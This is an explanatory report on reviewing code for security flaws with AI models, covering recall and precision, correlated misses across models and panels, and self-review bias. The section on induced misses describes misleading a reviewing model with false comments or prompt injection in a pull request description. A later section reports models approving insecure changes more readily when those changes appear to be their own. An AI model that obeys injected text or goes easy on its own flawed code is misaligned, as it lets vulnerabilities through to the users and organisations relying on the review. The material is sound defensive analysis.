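# Using Different AI Models to Review Software for Security, and How Those Models Can Be Manipulated

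## How AI models review code for security

Security code review means reading a program's source code to find mistakes that an attacker could use. Such a mistake, called a vulnerability or flaw, may let an outsider read private files or run commands on someone else's machine. For decades, human reviewers did this work with the help of programs that scan for fixed patterns. Organisations now also use large language models, which are AI systems that read and write ordinary language and code. A *reviewing model* is a large language model used to find or judge security flaws in code.

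AI code review is already widespread. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 500,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that 18 AI tools had reviewed on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools, sponsored a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by 10 November, compared with roughly 100 a month a year earlier, and credits AI with helping to find so many (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A researcher used Anthropic's Claude to find one of the flaws fixed in November, an Outlook flaw that attackers were already exploiting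 (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*). Models vary considerably in ability. In a test of eight leading models on real code changes, the weakest caught 32.5% of the known vulnerabilities and the strongest caught 78.1% (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*).

### One flaw, followed through a review

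Suppose a company's web application lets staff download reports. The reports sit in one directory on the server, and a short function, which web programmers call a handler, answers each request:

```python
def download(request):
    name = request.args["file"]
    path = os.path.join("/srv/reports", name)
    return send_file(path)
```

The handler takes a file name from the request, joins it to the directory's path and sends back whatever file is there. This works for `march.pdf`, but two dots in a file path mean the directory one level up, so a name that contains them can lead out of the reports directory to password files or other private data. This flaw is called path traversal and is listed as CWE-22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) traced 79% of its path-traversal cases to code that did not clean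 outside input well enough.

The same mistake appeared in a released product, Gradio, a Python library for building web pages around machine-learning models. One of its file-serving routes joined the requested path to a directory without ensuring that the result stayed inside it. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a fix that finds the true location of both the directory and the requested file, then refuses the request unless the file is inside the directory.

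A model reviewing the handler usually receives more than its four lines. It gets a prompt with instructions, some amount of code, and often tools for opening other files or running programs. The wording of the prompt matters a lot. The network company Cloudflare tried Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on more than fifty of its own repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model searched without focus when given a general request to find vulnerabilities. It did better when the prompt named one type of flaw and one function to check, and described where untrusted input enters. For the handler, such a prompt would name path traversal and the `download` function, and would mention that anyone on the internet can send a request.

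The model then reasons in writing. *SecPI* (2026) reproduces an example from a model writing a function that reads a user-named file from a given directory. The model tries an ordinary name, then one containing two dots, which resolves to a file outside the directory. It identifies the weakness as CWE-22 and decides to check that the resolved path starts with the directory's path. This check is nearly right, but if a programmer implements it as a plain text comparison, `/srv/reports-old` passes because it also starts with `/srv/reports`. The Gradio repair avoids this by comparing the paths directory by directory.

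The four lines alone don't show whether the handler is dangerous, because another part of the application may reject any name containing a slash before the handler runs. *DREA* (2026) describes this difficulty in real vulnerabilities, where the deciding evidence is often a check elsewhere in the repository, a project setting, or the route data takes between functions. Surface features are also little help, because safe and unsafe path-handling code call many of the same functions. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) concludes that they seem to differ in how the input, path and check are arranged.

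If the model classifies the handler as unsafe, it writes a *finding*, a report of one flaw that gives the line, the type of weakness, how an attacker's input reaches that line, and usually a suggested fix. The finding may be a *false alarm*. Cloudflare's engineers found that a model told to find bugs will report some even in code that has none, typically hedged with "possibly" or "could in theory".

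A *validator* is a model or program whose only task is to confirm or disprove another model's finding. Cloudflare runs its validator in a separate model session, with a different prompt and no way to report new flaws, and checks whether an outsider can reach the flaw as a separate task. In the example, the validator would look for the earlier check on file names. A *proof of concept*, a test or small program that shows a flaw by triggering it, provides better evidence. Here the test could place a harmless marker file outside the reports directory, request it through the handler on a test server, and check whether the server returns it. *Revelio* (2026) credits one system devoted to building such proofs with removing virtually all false positives. A failed proof is weaker evidence, since the validator may have built a poor test.

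Finally, a developer reads the finding and decides whether to fix the handler. In the survey Kerner reported, 74% said that a person checks the AI tool's findings every time or most of the time. This protects against false alarms but not against flaws the tool missed. Someone has to find those by reading the code without a finding to point them out. In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, although 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail.

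### Counting what a review finds

Suppose the application has ten real flaws, including the one in the handler, and a model reports twelve findings, six of which are real. The model's *recall*, the share of real flaws it finds, is 6/10, or 60%. Its *precision*, the share of its findings that are real, is 6/12, or 50%.

A team can usually reduce missed flaws by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Cloudflare tunes its system to over-report so that it misses less, which means more findings to check. GitHub does the opposite with its Copilot reviewer. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews, because the company prefers no comment to an unhelpful one.

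Precision is fairly easy to measure on live code, since a team only has to check the findings it has. The security company Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives across its products, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, which would put precision near 70%. But low precision can still mean little checking work if there are few findings. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four false positives. That is a precision of 20%, yet curl's maintainers remarked on how few false positives there were, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

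Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a live codebase contains. Researchers therefore test models on old versions of software whose flaws were discovered later. The resulting recall figures exclude any flaws that nobody has found yet.

Both measures also vary from one review to the next. A *run* is one complete review by one model in one configuration. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model that misses a vulnerability in one run may well report it in another. *Antaeus* (2026) repeated each review three times. Models exploring a repository on their own found a given confirmed vulnerability in under 60% of runs on average. Models that went through every function in turn found it in at most about 81%, and the paper's own system, which supplies context from the rest of the repository, in more than 85%.

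The *configuration* of a review is everything around the model: the prompt, the tools, the code shown to it and the reasoning effort (how much computation it may use before answering). A small change to the configuration can improve results more than an expensive one. In tests on general bugs, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that a prompt encouraging the model to explore improved performance by 5.8% at 1.10 times the cost. Using several agents (models that work in many steps with tools) improved it by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost.

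Most large reviews also need a *harness*, ordinary software that splits the review into tasks, calls the models, and stores and checks their results. Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex Security harness lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly by abstaining, while Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost. When two models run in different harnesses, the difference in their results therefore depends partly on the harnesses.

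A *vendor* is a company that trains models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and a *family* is a group of models with a common descent, such as Anthropic's Claude models. A *panel* is two or more reviewing models, or configurations of one model, that pool their results. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a panel that the security company Echo assembled from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Echo gave all three the same harness, code version and validation process, so differences in their results were more likely to come from the models themselves.

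### Judging a snippet, reviewing a change, searching a codebase

People use "code review" for three jobs that differ in what the model sees and in how it can fail.

In *snippet judgement*, the model receives code that someone has already chosen for review, often a single function, and classifies it as vulnerable or not. Given only the four-line handler, the model would have to guess whether a check exists elsewhere, and a wrong guess may reflect the missing context more than a lack of skill.

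*Pull request review* examines a proposed change to code. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) represents the input as the existing code and a set $\{\mathcal{C}, \Delta, \mathcal{M}\}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the series of commits (saved steps of work), $\Delta$ is the combined difference between the old and new code, and $\mathcal{M}$ is accompanying information such as the title, description and author. The output is a set of comments, each with a proposed correction. The reviewer has to consider how the change affects the rest of the program, and the dangerous line may not be in the change. For example, if a developer deletes the check in another file that protected the `download` handler, $\Delta$ shows the deleted lines but not `download`.

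It also matters how realistic the test changes are. Most earlier benchmarks derived the change under review from the later fix. Yang and colleagues instead used 265 tasks based on the actual commits that introduced vulnerabilities, in nine systems including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. A change derived from a fix tends to contain little besides the flaw, while a real commit can mix it with legitimate work. Flaws that people overlook also seem harder for models to find. In the *Lights-off* tests, the best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that humans had found before the change was added to the codebase, but 64.2% of those that humans found only afterwards.

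In *codebase search*, the model must find vulnerabilities in a repository without being told where to look. It has to trace a path from a point where outside data enters to an unsafe operation. *VulnGym* (2026) tests this with 408 vulnerability entries from 23 open-source projects. Models miss many vulnerabilities in this task because they never examine the relevant code. Cloudflare estimates that a single agent session on a 100,000-line repository usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of it before the model's working memory fills up.

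Recall on one of these tasks is a poor guide to recall on the others. OpenAI has reported that Aardvark, its tool for searching repositories, detected 92% of known and synthetic vulnerabilities, but *Revelio* notes that no details are available, so the figure is hard to compare with other results. Scores for *exploiting* flaws measure a different skill from finding them. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a clear advance at turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but was much less sure how far it surpassed earlier models at finding vulnerabilities.

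### Honest misses and induced misses

An *honest miss* is a failure on code written in good faith. For example, the model did not open the right file, or it trusted a check that was too weak. An *induced miss* is a failure that someone deliberately caused by writing the code, or the text around it, to mislead the model.

A developer who wants the flaw in the download handler to get through review might spread the file handling over several functions, none of which looks dangerous by itself, or add a comment falsely claiming that another component has already checked the name. Both tactics aim to mislead the model about the code, and they might deceive a human too. *Prompt injection* instead places text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. An injection in the pull request's description can succeed without making the handler look safe, as long as the model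 follows it and stops reviewing properly.

When a model misses accidental flaws, the usual remedy is to run it again or add another model. If two models each miss 40% of flaws and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 16% of flaws (0.4 × 0.4). That share rises if the models tend to miss the same flaws, which researchers measure as error correlation. But an attacker can look for a flaw that both models miss, so a low rate of joint misses on ordinary mistakes does not limit how often a deliberate flaw gets through. The recall figures above have the same limitation, because benchmarks built from ordinary development history do not measure how well a model reviews code from an author who is trying to deceive it.

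Giving the reviewing model more context is another good way to reduce accidental misses, but it can make it easier for attackers to cause misses deliberately. A model that is told the purpose of a change can detect when the code does something else. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) supplies its models with the pull request's description, linked issues and earlier discussion as well as the code, and GitHub's Copilot also reads linked issues. On an open project, strangers can write much of that text. Removing it would close one route for injection, but it would also remove information that helps the model review non-malicious code, and it would not prevent deception built into the code itself.

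A proof of concept is harder to manipulate than a model's judgment because it checks whether the server returns a marker file. But if a harness tests only what its models report, an attacker can prevent the test by keeping the models from reporting a vulnerable handler.

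## Why different models miss the same flaws

The share of flaws that two models both miss equals the product of their miss rates only if their errors are unrelated. Software engineers relied on the same condition decades before language models existed, in a method called *N-version programming*. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output, so a mistake in one version does no harm unless others fail on the same input. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs in its wing-flap controls, and Swedish State Railways used pairs of programs to control signals.

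*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that condition. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that one shared set would not weed out the mistakes the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

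Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the programs had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programmers checked whether the angle between the points was zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The specification did not cause this mistake. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests catch the one-off mistakes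 but miss the common ones. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed all 200 tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different agents did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agents and in which both programs failed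 at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average group failed on 131 inputs, compared with 387 for the average single program. But one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of that single-program average. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, the same number on which at least two programs failed together within each language. Voting apparently removed the unusual mistakes and left the common one.

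Both experiments are about writing code, which is a different task from reviewing it. But a reviewer who would have used the wrong circle in their own code may well miss the same mistake in someone else's.

### How often two models both miss a flaw

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of real flaws that two models miss. For each flaw, let $E_1$ be 1 if the first model misses it and 0 if it finds it, and define $E_2$ the same way for the second model. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both models miss the flaw, so its average over all real flaws is the *joint miss rate*, the share of flaws that both miss.

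The covariance of the two scores is that average minus $p_1p_2$. The *error correlation* $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 score with average $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Rearranging gives:

$$\text{joint miss rate} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this equation for false claims that two models both accept. A flaw that both models miss fits this description, because both have in effect accepted the false claim that the code is safe.

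If two models miss 30% and 40% of flaws, the first term is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, which is the share both miss when their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.4, the second term adds 0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 9%, so both models miss about 21% of flaws. Out of 100 real flaws, the better model misses 30. The second model would catch 18 of those if its errors were independent, but at this correlation it catches about 9, half as many, even though its own miss rate is still 40%.

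The joint miss rate can't exceed the better model's miss rate, here 30%, because the better model misses every flaw that both miss. This also limits the correlation. With miss rates of 30% and 40%, it can't exceed about 0.8, and it can reach 1 only if the miss rates are equal.

A second model with a lower miss rate can be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. Suppose a team replaces the second model, which misses 40% of flaws, with one that misses only 25% but has a correlation of 0.5 with the first model. The joint miss rate falls from 21% to about 17%, even though the two models' errors are now more correlated.

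### Where shared errors come from

Two models' misses would be somewhat correlated even if the models had nothing in common, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half the flaws in a codebase are easy and half are hard, and each model misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each half. Each model then misses 35% of all flaws. If their misses were independent overall, both models would miss the same flaw about 12% of the time. The actual rate is 18.5%, because both models miss 1% of the easy flaws and 36% of the hard ones in common. The correlation between their misses is about 0.27.

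A flaw can also be hard to find because of how a team set up the review. Adding a model from another vendor will not help much if it gets the same four lines of the download handler and the evidence needed to identify the flaw is in another file.

Overlapping training data is another likely cause. Models from different vendors learn from much of the same public code, including its bad practices. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) had seven models write code for 500 security-sensitive tasks, then used Z3, a program that solves logical conditions, to look for inputs that would trigger a flaw. All seven models wrote C code that reserves memory for $n$ items without checking whether $n$ times the item size is too large for the computer's number format. If it is, the program reserves too little memory and can later write past the end of it.

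Blain and Noiseux think the models learned to omit the overflow check from C code on the internet, which they say overwhelmingly lacks it. In a smaller test with 50 tasks, they explicitly told models to guard against this kind of overflow, and the rate of memory-allocation flaws barely changed. This fits their explanation, but they did not examine any training data. They founded the company Cobalt AI and measured the flaws with an analysis tool called COBALT.

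Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurement of what makes models err alike, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The one run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

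| Leaderboard | Wrong answers that matched | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors again correlated when compared with human ratings.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much different factors contribute to models agreeing when they are wrong. Two models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, a larger effect than sharing a company. The best models from rival vendors may therefore make more similar mistakes than a strong model and a weak one.

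These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they can't go into the equation for the joint miss rate. When two models miss a flaw, neither reports anything, so there are no wrong answers to compare. The percentages better fit a case in which both models notice a problem and give the same mistaken diagnosis.

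Common ancestry produces some of the closest matches. Two related Llama models from Meta, one that handles images and one that is text-only, gave the same answer on 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A vendor's name does not always reveal where a model came from. For example, the security models promoted in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* are branded SuperIntel, but their developers built them by further training an open-source model with 80 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

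Models can also resemble each other because one was trained on the outputs of the other, stronger model. This practice, called *distillation*, can pass on the stronger model's mistakes along with its skills. Developers rarely say whose outputs they used, so the effect on error correlation is hard to measure.

Similar training methods may narrow the range of errors further. Many vendors adjust their models using people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues in which a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and models trained on human feedback gave even more uniform outputs. But that research compared outputs from the same model, so it is only indirect evidence about why two vendors' models agree.

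A model's family is a useful but unreliable guide to which other models share its mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, grouped 37 models by their wrong answers on a multiple-choice test. Anthropic's models ended up together, and the Llama models mostly did too. But Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct differed sharply from every other model in the test, including closely related Llama models.

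### Panels of more than two models

The equation covers only two models. For larger panels, one approach is to convert the average correlation into a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this for nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The formula is:

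$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

$k$ is the number of models and $\bar\varphi$ is the average error correlation across all pairs, calculated the same way as $\rho$. Nine models count as nine votes if the correlation is 0 and as one vote if it is 1. Kohli measured an average of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five of the models were already worth 1.96 votes on average. At this correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

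The nine-model panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than its best single member at 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli also checked whether hard items could explain this. He sorted the items by how much the 100 people had disagreed, and simulated models that had the same error rates at each level of disagreement but otherwise erred independently. The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one. Difficulty, measured this way, explained only 6.8% of the gap. The rest may come from things the models share with each other but not with people, such as training data. Or the items that are hard for models may differ from those that divide people.

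A figure of 2.18 votes is useful for majority voting, but it does not give the rate at which all the judges on a panel are wrong about the same item. The average judge was wrong on about 32% of items, so 2.18 independent judges would all be wrong on about 8.6% of items (0.325 to the power 2.18). The panel's actual rate was 5.1%. A security panel that follows up every finding any member reports misses a flaw only when all its members miss it, so the mistakes they all share matter most.

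Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured $\beta$, the share of questions that every model on a panel gets wrong. No way of choosing among the models' answers can get those questions right, so the panel's accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$. Likewise, in security review, recall can't exceed 1 minus the joint miss rate, no matter how a team chooses among its models' findings. Finding the flaws that every model misses takes something from outside the panel, such as a person or a testing tool.

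Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have scored at most 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. Any smaller panel drawn from the 67 would also fail on those 17 problems, and possibly on others that only the excluded models solved.

The correlations between pairs of models underestimated how often all 67 would fail on the same problem. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted that this would happen on 2.1% of problems, and a more detailed version with a separate correlation for each pair predicted 2.3%. The measured rate is uncertain because there were only 17 joint failures, but Chen's 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1% is still above both predictions.

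Better pairwise data would not solve the problem, because pairwise figures do not determine the joint rate once there are three or more models. A small example makes this clear. Two panels, X and Y, each have three models and review code with four flaws:

| Flaw | Models on panel X that miss it | Models on panel Y that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 and 3 |
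| D | 3 | none |

In both panels, each model misses two of the four flaws, and each pair of models has exactly one miss in common. If the misses were independent, we would expect the same overlap (0.5 × 0.5 = 25%), so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all the models in panel X miss flaw A, whereas every flaw is caught by at least one model in panel Y.

Chen thinks the extra failures come from a small set of questions that no model answers correctly. Suppose every model misses the same 5% of flaws, and each independently misses 20% of the rest. One model then misses 24% of all flaws, two models both miss 8.8%, and three all miss 5.8%. Ten models still all miss about 5%, and adding more models of the same kind won't lower that. A pairwise correlation doesn't separate the flaws that every model misses from those that only some miss, so it can't show how low the combined miss rate can go.

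Other tasks gave similar results, except for multiple-choice questions. All 18 models tested failed the same five of 63 hard programming-contest problems (7.9%). For almost every graduate-level multiple-choice science question, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, every model failed the same ten. When options are given, at least one model usually picks the right one, perhaps by luck. Snippet judgement resembles multiple choice because the model chooses between "vulnerable" and "safe". Codebase search is more like a question without options, so tests on snippets probably understate how often a whole panel misses a flaw in a repository.

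### Choosing models from different families

An obvious response is to build a panel of models from different vendors. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 models from five families and five sets of true and false claims. For their main comparison, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity rather than its written answers.

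Pairs of models from different families made less similar errors than pairs from the same family, but they accepted the same false claims about as often. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, while the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, and the share that both accepted was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

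The equation for the joint miss rate explains why. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors in these tests. The other half came from the $p_1p_2$ term, which depends on accuracy alone, so reducing the correlation by a quarter changes the total by about one percentage point. The comparison was also partly unfair to mixed pairs, because two of the families contained only one model each, and both models were weaker than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the benefit of mixing families was still at most about one point. Individual pairs differed much more, with shared acceptance ranging from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn more by testing particular pairs than by looking at who made the models.

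Using different models can still work better than running one model several times. In one of Chen's tests, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. Combining three answers from different models beat combining three from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. Most of the gain seems to come from using a different model, and a smaller part from using one from a different family.

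### Shared blind spots in security tests

None of these four studies tested security review. Kim and colleagues used exam questions and résumés, Kohli mainly used pairs of sentences, Chen used maths, science and programming problems, and Gorbett and colleagues used simple claims and short texts. Their equations apply to code review, but the values they measured may be different there.

The direct evidence on security is thinner. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* gave 150 functions to six general-purpose models and to SuperIntel's Defense model, which the paper's authors developed and promote. Some functions defeated all seven. The paper does not give a count, but it names three pairs of weaknesses that the models confused:

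- weak cryptography (CWE-327) and passwords or keys written into the code (CWE-798)
- tricking a server into sending a request (CWE-918) and redirecting a user to another site (CWE-601)
- a missing permission check (CWE-862) and an incorrect one (CWE-863)

Some of these misses are probably disagreements about labels. The scoring required the exact CWE number, so a model that found a faulty permission check but called it "missing" instead of "incorrect" got no credit. A developer who read that finding would still look at the right code.

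The published scores also show that at most six of the test's 78 vulnerable functions (7.7%) were missed by every model, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the other 72 right. Some of those six may have been mislabelled rather than missed. However, Sonnet also flagged 43% of the safe functions.

All the models also falsely flagged some of the same safe code, so agreement between models does not prove that a finding is real. The paper suggests that models tend to answer "vulnerable" because material about security contains too many examples of vulnerable code. It also reports that its own model correctly passed some safe C code that all six general-purpose models flagged, but the sample is small and the result favors the product the paper promotes.

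When every model fails on the same item, the test may be wrong. In Bradley's data, all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, but six of those questions had an incorrect answer key or more than one correct option. When every model misses the same flaw in a vulnerability benchmark, it therefore makes sense to recheck the label first.

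Models searching real codebases often report quite different flaws, but they can still miss some of the same ones. Comparing their findings won't reveal these shared misses, because no model reported them.

### Models reviewing code from their own family

AI tools now write much of the code that AI tools review, so the same model family often does both jobs. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a model family may overlook the same vulnerabilities it tends to create. Similarly, *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) notes that a model writing security hints for itself can't flag vulnerabilities it doesn't know about. Neither paper measures how often these problems occur.

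Blain and Noiseux took 89 programs in which Z3 had proved a flaw and asked the model that wrote each program to review it for vulnerabilities. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21.3%.

| Model | Own vulnerable programs recognised |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |

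In most cases, then, the models could recognise the flaw when asked to look for it, so a lack of knowledge did not cause them to write it. But the test can't show whether a model is worse at reviewing its own code, because no model reviewed another model's programs. The test also used only vulnerable programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have got a perfect score. All five models are now old.

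*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote the work with reviews by other companies' models, though it covered errors in general, not security flaws specifically. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each piece. New sessions of Claude then reviewed the work, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models.

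In the main comparison, a Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 in common. Both missed 65 errors, or 43%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 36%, so the equation gives an error correlation of about 0.31. Two Claude reviews both missed 86 errors (57%). The mixed pair may have done better than the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because the models came from different vendors, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 145 errors for which Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could be chance.

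On the code modules alone, Claude was not at an obvious disadvantage when reviewing its own work. Its precision was 46.9% and its recall 36.7%, compared with 35.6% and 40.0% for GPT-5.4, which also saw the original request. Song matched findings to planted errors with an automatic program and did not check the matches by hand, so small differences mean little.

A more basic problem is that Claude planted these errors on purpose, so it already knew how to make them. The test leaves out the mistakes Claude makes without noticing, the ones a shared blind spot would hide. A better test would collect accidental vulnerabilities from several models and have every model review its own code and every other model's.

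Models may also review their own work leniently because they favour it. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT models gave higher scores to text answers from their own model families, while Llama and Mistral models did not. For code, much of this apparent favouritism may be due to style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to a programming task without knowing who wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but two other models also chose Claude's from the same pairs about 64% of the time. Much of the remaining difference came from Claude's preference for code with written explanations. After the researchers put all the code into a uniform format, Claude showed no significant preference for its own.

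The way code is presented to the model has a clearer effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models from three families and found that they judged insecure changes to be less risky, and approved them more often, when the changes appeared to be their own. The effect was strongest when the change appeared as the model's own earlier message in the same conversation. Telling a model that it had written the change was not enough to cause the bias. Reviewing in a new session removes that cue but does not change the model's training. In Song's data, Claude found much the same errors in a new session as in the conversation where it had written the work.

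## What several models find in the same code

When models search a whole codebase, their findings overlap much less than the shared mistakes in the previous section might suggest. Echo's panel of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched three open-source projects and produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeated reports, false positives, issues an attacker can't reach, and behaviour the projects document as intended, which left 121 distinct issues. According to Mitchell, 100 of these were each reported by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

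Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, concluded that a defender relying on one model might never see a flaw that an attacker finds with another. That may be true, either because the models are good at finding different kinds of flaws or because each finds only a small, partly random share of all the flaws.

### Comparisons on whole applications

Echo tested two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. Mythos had the most validated findings, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project, and GLM-5.3 found valid issues that the other two missed. The search cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with Sol and $22 with GLM.

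Not all of the 121 issues are proven vulnerabilities. The models rated 55 of them High or Critical, and automated proof-of-concept tests confirmed 31 at High severity. The models also differed on what counts as a flaw. In the JavaScript package, GLM rated one issue Critical, Mythos rated it High, and Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Testing showed its severity was Low. All three models had evidently detected the same behaviour, so the low overlap may be partly due to how they classify behaviour rather than which behaviour they detect.

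Security Research Labs, a consultancy known as SRLabs, compared four models on a finance application and a voting application. Nohl, in *Beyond Fable*, reports these counts of findings, which nobody has checked in full for false alarms:

| Model | Finance application | Voting application |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 49 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17 | not run |

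Only two of the 53 categories of vulnerability appeared in all four models' findings. This slightly exaggerates the differences between the models, because Gemma wasn't given the voting application and couldn't have found anything that appeared only there. The setups also differed. Claude got a general instruction and chose which files to read, GLM got explicit steps, and the two small models got six separate tasks with exact file paths. The low overlap therefore can't be attributed to the models alone.

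Two commercial products overlapped even less. Aikido, a security company, paid the consultancy Doyensec to test its product against one from XBOW on two open-source applications chosen at random from 442. A senior researcher checked every finding by hand. Aikido's product found 49 vulnerabilities and XBOW's found 31, with only three in common. But XBOW's product tests a running application from the outside, while Aikido's reads the source code, so they worked from different evidence.

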